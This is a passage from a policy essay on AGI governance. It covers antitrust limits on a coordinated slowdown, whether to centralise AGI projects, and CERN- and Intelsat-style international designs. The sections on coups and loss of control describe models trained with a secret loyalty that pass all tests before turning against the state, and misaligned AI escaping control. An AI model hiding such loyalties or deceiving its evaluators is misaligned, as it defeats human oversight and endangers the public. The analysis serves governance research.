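| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | One company's failed test can stop another company's work | Medium |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | A direct promise to restrict supply | High, with a danger of per se illegality |

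The legally safest way for companies to coordinate a slowdown is also the weakest. In RAND's model of an AI race, restraint lasts only if each side can detect cheating and respond to it. To do this, companies would need notification duties, verification and penalties, but Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement exists.

An agreement to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic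 and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who do not have to follow federal policy.

Sharing test methods or warning each other about security flaws is easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to slow down, because it takes no product off the market. According to Just Security, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperate to a limited extent through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Legal uncertainty could still discourage such useful work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing and pooled resources among the projects that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter.

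The first lawsuit came within days of Amodei's September essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the slowdown could have harmed paying subscribers. Stan reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's remark about not waiting for one.

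The plaintiffs will need more than similar statements to show a conspiracy, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors who merely act alike have not necessarily conspired. The suit still puts companies in an awkward position, because rivals who fear each other can build trust by announcing that they will slow down if the others do, but such an announcement is also the sort of evidence that plaintiffs look for. Anthropic made almost exactly this announcement in June.

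### The exemption and the "moat"

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is anything that protects a profitable company from competitors.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had made the same objection in September. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He reasons that regulation protects established companies from newcomers by raising the cost of entering the market, and that an exemption would then allow the established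 companies to stop competing with each other.

The government's position may not be final. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that, at a later event, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, while Europe's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI. The European argument is a good answer to the danger of concentrated power, because competition gives customers a choice and spreads control among several companies, but it is a poor answer to the danger of a race, which competition causes.

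Some legislators have been more receptive to an antitrust exemption for AI. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Senator Schiff, also contains an exemption. The bill's definitions cover stolen model weights, copied capabilities and malicious code, so it seems better suited to joint defence against attackers than to an agreement on pace.

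### Legal routes to cooperation

Lawyers have proposed several alternatives to a broad exemption, the simplest of which is new official guidance. From 2000 until the end of the Biden administration, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew these without a replacement, and in February 2026 asked the public whether to issue new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason.

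Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for its view before they act. This suits a detailed proposal with an auditor and fixed thresholds. But the answer often takes months, which is too slow if a dangerous capability has just appeared. Another procedure limits the liability of companies that notify the government of a joint research venture. The Just Security analysis adds that this procedure generally requires a formal contract, which fast-moving safety work may not have.

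Congress could instead create a narrow safe harbour from antitrust law. It has already exempted companies that share information about cybersecurity threats, and Lawfare published a proposal to use that exemption as a model for AI safety. An exemption for sharing information would not automatically cover an agreement to stop training.

Antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most often said that AI companies need no exemption from antitrust law but would benefit from guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One expert recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. Another suggested leaving the work to a standard-setting organisation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues that companies have more room to cooperate under existing law than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety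 Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

These answers are persuasive for shared testing but less so for a joint pause. Federal guidance cannot stop a consumer or a state from suing, and it does not bind the courts. The more a pause relies on mutual promises, the more the companies would risk on how a judge decides a new question. Felstead considers a binding statute the cleanest solution. If the law requires every developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that obeys is not conspiring with anyone. In June, he saw no sign that Congress would pass such a statute soon.

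Amodei's proposed law would take this route, which would largely solve the problem under the Sherman Act. It would not resolve Ferguson's objections, because he opposes the regulations as well as the exemption.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices and profits high. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which currently leads the race, and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but notes that it has not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are harsher and call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too want AI safety talks held under a different structure.

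The companies reply that none of them can stop alone. Felstead quotes Anthropic's argument that a unilateral pause would only change who is in front. He also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

Events in autumn 2026 show that this reply is only partly right. OpenAI unilaterally stopped training its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed its next run in November. Companies can evidently bear short interruptions without an agreement. But a company that stopped alone for the year or more that Amodei wants would probably fall behind several rivals. A long slowdown therefore requires coordination, though companies are also postponing some precautions that they could take without it.

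An agreement to slow down may reduce a real danger and still enrich its members. How much it favours the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose a follower is three months behind. If every company halves its speed, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. If the agreement instead stops everyone at the same capability threshold, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. A threshold is therefore less useful to a leader that wants to protect its position, unless the safeguards needed to cross it are so expensive that only rich companies can afford them.

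Amodei has taken some positions that an incumbent seeking protection might avoid. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than a federal one, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. These positions count in his favour, but not decisively, since a large company can follow many sets of state rules more easily than a newcomer can. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but doubts the wider strategy, because Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

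Motives are hard to observe, so a regulator should look at whom the agreement restrains. A safety agreement should not restrict prices, customers or models that have already passed their tests. It should admit new companies on the same terms as existing members, and someone other than the members should decide when a limit no longer applies. If prices rise while spending on safety does not, the agreement is probably operating as a cartel.

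A safety agreement would be easiest to tell from a cartel if the leader's model failed a safety test and a smaller rival's comparable model passed it. Under a safety agreement, the leader would stop, even if it lost its lead, while the rival continued to develop and sell its model. Members of a cartel would find a reason to relax the test or to stop the rival as well.

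## Should AGI be built by one project or several?

Centralising AGI development means merging several projects into one, usually with government involvement. The main attraction is that a single project could delay a training run on its own, whereas rival companies that want to slow down together need a reason to trust each other, a way to detect cheating and a way to comply with antitrust law. A merged project would also have more computing power than any of its parts, and it might be easier to guard.

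In a Forethought analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that if all Western AGI projects merged, Western developers would race each other less and power would become more concentrated, though they do not know by how much. They cannot tell whether a merger would calm or intensify the race with China, or whether it would make the theft of a model less likely.

### Would a bigger lead calm China or provoke it?

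Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of China, and a merger that pools several companies' chips adds six months. The merged project could then spend up to fifteen months on safety before China caught up, so speeding up early can reduce racing later. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival.

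The American lead might not grow by six months. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might innovate less because fewer teams would be competing. China could also merge its own projects, perhaps faster than the United States. If China gained six months too, the American lead would return to nine months and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

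China's response to a merger probably depends on what its leaders fear most. If they are afraid enough of losing control of AI, they may stop racing once they are far behind, like the laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If they mainly fear domination by the winner, a larger American lead gives them a stronger reason to race, spy or sabotage. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race.

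A government that has justified a merger by the need to beat China may also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment. The Manhattan Project gives this worry some support. It began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project carried on, and Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. In the Armstrong model, a merger that increased enmity as much as it increased the lead would not improve safety.

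How much a merger would reduce racing among Western companies depends on how well governments could regulate the race without one. Hadshar and Davidson wrote in 2024 that governments could quite feasibly regulate away the race's bad effects, in which case a merger adds little. But they named weak regulation as one of the main ways their judgement could be wrong, and that judgement looks more doubtful two years later, with American federal rules still mostly voluntary.

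### Is one project easier to guard?

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the product of an expensive training run almost free. When several companies are within a few months of each other, a thief can pick the one with the weakest defences and still get a model close to the frontier. A single project would give thieves fewer targets, and it could use the government's best protection.

A single project would also be a more tempting target. A rival state might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. The Manhattan Project had military security, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely followed an American design.

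The US government could also protect several companies without merging them, by setting strict security standards or providing the security itself. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources to get through strong defences and would have more reason to try after a merger. Keeping the weights from these weaker groups would still be useful if the weights could help a terrorist build a weapon. But it would do less to protect the American lead, because China is the country most able to use stolen weights to catch up.

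### Seizing power without supporters

Hadshar and Davidson weigh these uncertain gains against the concentration of power. A merged project would have no rival to expose its misconduct. It would also face no competitive pressure to sell its best models, so the rest of the world might have only much weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government, because a president has time to get involved in one project but not in ten.

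At worst, this could end in a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Coups normally need many people's cooperation, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters would not need this cooperation if they had AI that obeyed them and could do the work of soldiers and officials.

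A head of government could openly replace people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. The leader of an AI project could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave well in every test and turn against the state only after the army had installed them. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman skill in cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy, and use it to build up power until they could stage a coup. Recursive self-improvement would make secret loyalties in particular easier to hide, because fewer human researchers would be close enough to the work to notice them.

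Davidson and colleagues propose checks on all of these, and having several projects helps with some more than others.

| Danger | Proposed check | Do several projects supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials | Rules that government AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Hardly: a government can buy from whichever company asks fewest questions |
| Models with a secret loyalty | Independent audits, and military systems from several suppliers | Partly: rivals have the skill to find a hidden loyalty but cannot see each other's training |
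| Insiders with exclusive access to the best AI | Sharing the best models with several outside groups | Largely, if rivals are close behind and sell what they build |

Buying AI models from several suppliers limits the damage if one model has a secret loyalty. If an army's robots run on models from three independent developers, a plotter at one of them controls only a third of the force. But more projects also mean more leaders who might try to seize power, though each would have a smaller chance of success. Open-weight models could be a further check, but they have their own risks.

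Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, and no existing army of robots could hold a capital city, so the case rests on a plausible mechanism rather than on precedent. The plotters would also be in danger from their own AI. When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader commented that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them with few people left to control it, which would make it easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. A merger that made a coup easier could therefore also make it easier to lose control of AI.

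Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think centralisation is bad because they have seen no design that would reliably hold a single project to its checks once it became powerful. They are more confident that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of AI companies, is the most direct form of centralisation. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Such a project would answer to an elected government instead of shareholders, and the president could stop a dangerous training run without negotiating with anyone.

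A US national project would be less democratic than it looks. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would exclude nearly everyone else from ownership and influence. Americans might not have much control either. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. A similarly secret AGI project would lack the outside observers that Davidson and colleagues consider essential.

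A government can control a company closely without owning it. Private firms such as Lockheed Martin make most advanced American weapons. The US government is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance and places its own inspectors in their factories. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make a company accept government orders and fill them first. Officials can also cap foreign shareholders' holdings in these firms or restrict their votes.

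Hadshar and Davidson argue that centralisation is not inevitable. They accept that rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but see no reason for it to fall to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still make a profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

A company that pulls far ahead through recursive self-improvement is harder to deal with. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to nearly its best models. It could also require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. These rules would limit the lead but also give the leader less time to pause before its rivals caught up. They would have to come into force early, while the company was still too weak to defy them.

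### Letting the world buy shares

Bostrom prefers a model he calls open global investment. Private companies would develop AGI under the host country's regulations, and people, funds and governments all over the world could buy their shares. He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. The model resembles the present arrangement, so it would be quicker to set up than a jointly owned project like Intelsat. Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders would have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them, and that influential investors in every country would resist any attempt to seize them.

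Foreigners would get some income. Bostrom compares distributions using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide and about 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally. Open investment is slightly more equal, but both figures mean that most people in the world own next to nothing. Late buyers also pay a price that already reflects high expectations. Someone who buys into Anthropic at a valuation of $2 trillion doubles their money only if the company becomes worth $4 trillion.

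The host country also taxes the profits before foreign shareholders receive their share. Suppose foreigners own 20% of an American company that makes a profit of $100 billion and pays out everything left after tax. Corporate tax at the federal rate of 21% reduces their share from $20 billion to $15.8 billion. The standard 30% tax on dividends paid abroad reduces it to about $11 billion. Treaties lower the tax on dividends for investors from many countries, but Congress could raise the tax on the company. Bostrom accepts that other states might prefer an intergovernmental project for this reason.

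Investors can buy a share of an AGI company's income more easily than they can buy influence over it. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world can buy shares with one vote each, while founders and other key parties hold shares with 1,000 votes each. If the founders own 1% of the company in these special shares and everyone else owns ordinary ones, the founders have 91% of the votes, and foreigners who own 40% of the company have under 4%. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed too, but founders have little reason to agree. Even a large block of votes would not help a country if the American government banned the export of the company's best models. He therefore expects China, for example, to keep its own projects, though perhaps with less urgency.

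It is also unclear whether shareholders could prevent expropriation. The US government could promise, perhaps by treaty, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Bostrom also suggests a shared off switch, with several countries holding cryptographic keys. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed regular messages from any four of them, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines.

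These protections conflict with the other aims of a single project. Weights stored in more countries are easier to steal. A host government that suspected rivals of planning to use the switch could replace the hardware, and would be most tempted to when AI became decisive for national security. The investors' influence may be the more reliable protection, since a government that seized the company would anger pension funds and wealthy supporters at home.

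Bostrom also thinks that regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. The company might then need an unusually close relationship with the government, with officials working inside the company or a formal partnership. This would bring back some of the concentration of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson. Bostrom argues that the company and the government would both have significant power, so each could check the other.

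### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who decides how a frontier model may be used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

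The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

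In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security days before he treated it as a threat. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

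A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result on a parallel designation under another law. It upheld, by two votes to one, Hegseth's decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found his decision reasonable and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the decision a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

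Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

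The dispute supports the case for several projects, up to a point. The government could turn to other suppliers, and Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If Anthropic had been the only AGI developer, an unelected company would have had a veto over an elected government, unless the government compelled it to comply. If the project had been nationalised, no company could have refused. But competition made the refusal less effective, because the Pentagon could buy AI from a company with fewer objections. Having several projects may therefore do more to protect a government from a company than to protect citizens from a government.

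The appeals ruling could also make it harder to build the checks that Davidson and colleagues want. An AI that refuses to help with a coup is compatible with "all lawful uses", because a coup is illegal. But a commander may not want any system that decides for itself whether an order is lawful, and the majority's concern about models failing mid-operation could apply to such a system too. Anthropic has warned that American firms now risk punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

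Bostrom's model needs to account for the fact that a government can do great damage to a company without expropriating it. A promise not to nationalise Anthropic would not have helped its shareholders in February. To reassure foreign investors, a government would also have to limit its power to blacklist a company. The Pentagon is unlikely to accept such a limit for a technology it considers vital.

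### More projects, more chances to lose control

The best argument for a single project is that more projects mean more chances of an accident. Each project that builds AI far more capable than its staff might lose control of it, and one failure could be enough to harm everyone. If each of n projects has an independent chance p of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

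| Risk per project | One project | Three projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |

Having several AGI projects is risky even if all the developers have good intentions. If five careful developers each have to judge whether a new kind of system is safe to build, the most optimistic one will build it first, and that developer is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

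If each project has a 5% risk of its AI escaping control, merging five projects into one lowers the total risk by about 18 percentage points. A merger would then be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of something equally bad, such as a permanent dictatorship, by at least as much. At 1% per project, the benefit is only about four points, and a modest increase in the risk of a coup would cancel it. Whether to centralise therefore depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who accepts the rest of their analysis but thinks the danger is much greater could reasonably favour a single project.

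However, the formula probably exaggerates the benefit of a merger. AI companies use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could affect all of them, which would make five projects not much more dangerous than one. A Western merger also leaves China's projects in place. If five Western projects and one Chinese project each have a 5% chance of losing control, the total risk is 26%, and merging the Western ones reduces it to 10%. But if China reacted to the merger by racing, and the two remaining projects raced so hard that each had a 15% chance of losing control, the total would be 28%, slightly higher than without the merger.

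There are ways to reduce the number of dangerous decisions without a full merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Alternatively, a single project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies that would adapt and sell them. The shared project would limit the most dangerous training to one place, but a secret loyalty in its models might pass to every company that used them. An approval body avoids this risk if its inspectors understand the models well enough to refuse permission. Starting with approvals is also easier to reverse, because a government can still order a merger later, whereas breaking up a merged project would require the people who run it to give up their power.

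## What would a jointly owned international project look like?

A single AGI project might be easier to trust if several states owned it, because partners could demand records, vote against a plan or withdraw their money. People usually call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first suggested it publicly at a summit in the city in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. People now use the name for at least four different designs.

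### Four designs with one name

A safety research centre would study how to make AI safe without trying to build the most capable models. Ho and colleagues described such a centre in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, points out that it would need privileged access to the companies' models and training data. The centre would not change who controls AI. It could make a race less dangerous by giving every developer better safety methods, but a company that skips precautions to save time could ignore the new methods too.

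A shared computing facility would give scientists and smaller companies access to chips they cannot afford. The European Union's latest step towards one is a call for seven "gigafactories", huge data centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Swissinfo describes them as an attempt at a CERN for AI. In October the European Commission also launched RAISE, through which companies and foundations pledge resources such as models, computing power and data to researchers. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to take part (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). Shared computing lets more people do AI research, but it gives the leading developers no reason to slow down.

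A third design is a European competitor to the American and Chinese companies. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, argues that Europe needs enough computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models. On 2 December 2026 seven EU countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the Élysée, the French presidency. The countries plan to add 100 million hours of graphics processor time a year. The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

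A hundred million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of GPUs. EFAI therefore can't overtake the leaders by scale, though it plans to look beyond large language models and might find a method that needs less computing. That would give Europe some control over AI and add another competitor to the race.

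In the strictest design, the joint project is the only body in the world allowed to train frontier models. This would end the race if every state obeyed, but it would also put all control in one institution, so much would depend on which members could outvote the others.

### How CERN and Intelsat worked

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and small countries. Each member has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. The founding treaty keeps CERN out of military work and requires it to make its results public. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a European AI research network attributes CERN's success partly to stable long-term funding under a treaty, a scientific and a political delegate from each member, and a rule that only governments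 pay. EFAI differs on the last point because companies, including the AI chip seller AMD, are providing most of its announced cash.

Intelsat had a commercial purpose. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own system, which would probably have served only rich countries. The American government wanted a system that also reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

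In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to set up a global satellite communications system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Votes were based on each member's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The formula counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, and gave the United States just over 60% of the votes. New members reduced everyone's share, but the American share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including budgets and contracts, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed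 after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's members got satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to the technology and the right to own ground stations. Members' companies also received contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

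To get a quick deal on favourable terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate later. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over the next six years, and made it easier to set up regional systems. Because ownership still depended on use, the American stake shrank to about a fifth by the late 1990s as other countries' traffic grew.

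By then Intelsat was losing business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. It had to cut its prices on busy routes between rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to do the same in poor countries. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the American political motive for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Does AGI share the conditions that made them possible?

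| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Little direct value | Some, but armed forces built separate classified systems | Potentially decisive |
| Who led the technology | Scientists on public money | AT&T and the US government, which owned all American launchers | Private companies, which own the models and most of the chips |
| Why partners needed each other | To share the cost | For ground stations and radio frequencies | For chips, the machines that make them, talent and money |
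| Cost of sharing results | Low | Moderate | Could help rivals catch up or criminals build weapons |

CERN is a poor model for a frontier AI project. Its members could publish everything because knowing the mass of a particle gave a rival little advantage and threatened no company's market. Belfield calls this difference a serious disanalogy and thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage would be too high. Science Diplomacy reports that critics of the European plans have also called the CERN label misleading, because today's politics are not comparable to those of the 1950s and AI research does not need all its computing in one place. CERN's openness suits a safety research centre much better, since everyone benefits when a rival's AI is safer.

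Intelsat is a closer match because it had commercial, strategic and some military value. The United States could have built the system alone but chose to bring in partners without pressure from them. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States has even more reason to bring in partners for AGI, because it depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print them. But partners with more to offer can hold out for better terms, which would slow the negotiations.

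The lead held by private companies is a bigger obstacle. AT&T needed a government rocket to launch a satellite, so the US government could decide how the industry would develop. AI companies need power stations and permits from governments, but they already have the models, staff and data centres. A joint project would have to hire these companies, buy them or forbid them to continue.

Intelsat also depended on a shared expectation that the American lead would shrink, which may not hold for AGI. The United States therefore wanted the most control in the early years, and the Europeans could accept little influence at first because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. If recursive self-improvement makes the leader's advantage grow, the partners' bargaining position will weaken over time, and the United States might not need anything from them by the time of the renegotiation.

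The Manhattan Project gives allies another reason to be wary. According to Belfield, Britain and Canada handed over research and some of their scientists, had no part in the decisions, and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

### A draft treaty for AGI

MacAskill drafted a treaty based on the Intelsat model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively considers such a project the most desirable of the feasible options, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the proposal as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and says Forethought does not currently plan to continue this research. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but wants a concrete plan to exist in case some event suddenly makes leaders willing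 to consider one.

MacAskill's plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. He concedes that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any say.

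| Owner | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members | 15% in total | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, including non-members | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Members only |
| Later members, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Most questions need only a simple majority of the votes, which the United States holds alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Major decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits apply to the AI's values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Six of the nine founders have to agree, so any four of the smaller ones can block a major decision, even though together they might own only about 7% of the project.

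MacAskill's proposal includes a founders' veto, but his draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This could leave the allies with no power. Suppose companies buy the whole 23% that is for sale. If only voting shares count, and non-members' shares cannot vote, the United States has 52 of at most 77 votes, slightly over two-thirds. If all equity counts, the United States needs the support of nearly every other founder, because the founders, including the United States, own only 67% in total. A final treaty would have to specify which shares count and restore the founders' veto.

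Training is also missing from the list of major decisions, so allies could stop the project from deploying a superintelligence but could not directly stop it from building one. A model can be dangerous before it is deployed. Allies would have some indirect influence, because the policy that sets safety conditions for development needs two-thirds of the votes.

### What the project could do that others could not

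Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They would also have to let inspectors check that they were not making the model able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project would therefore have a monopoly on systems that could drive recursive self-improvement, while other developers could still make large models for uses such as forecasting. MacAskill is unsure whether this distinction is technically feasible. It looks difficult because writing software and analysing experiments are valuable in most industries and also make up much of AI research.

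Smaller efforts could continue freely. If EFAI's GPUs are comparable to Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their top speed, a year of its public computing time comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a seventh of the limit. Newer chips might double or triple that figure. The project could change the limit as training becomes more efficient.

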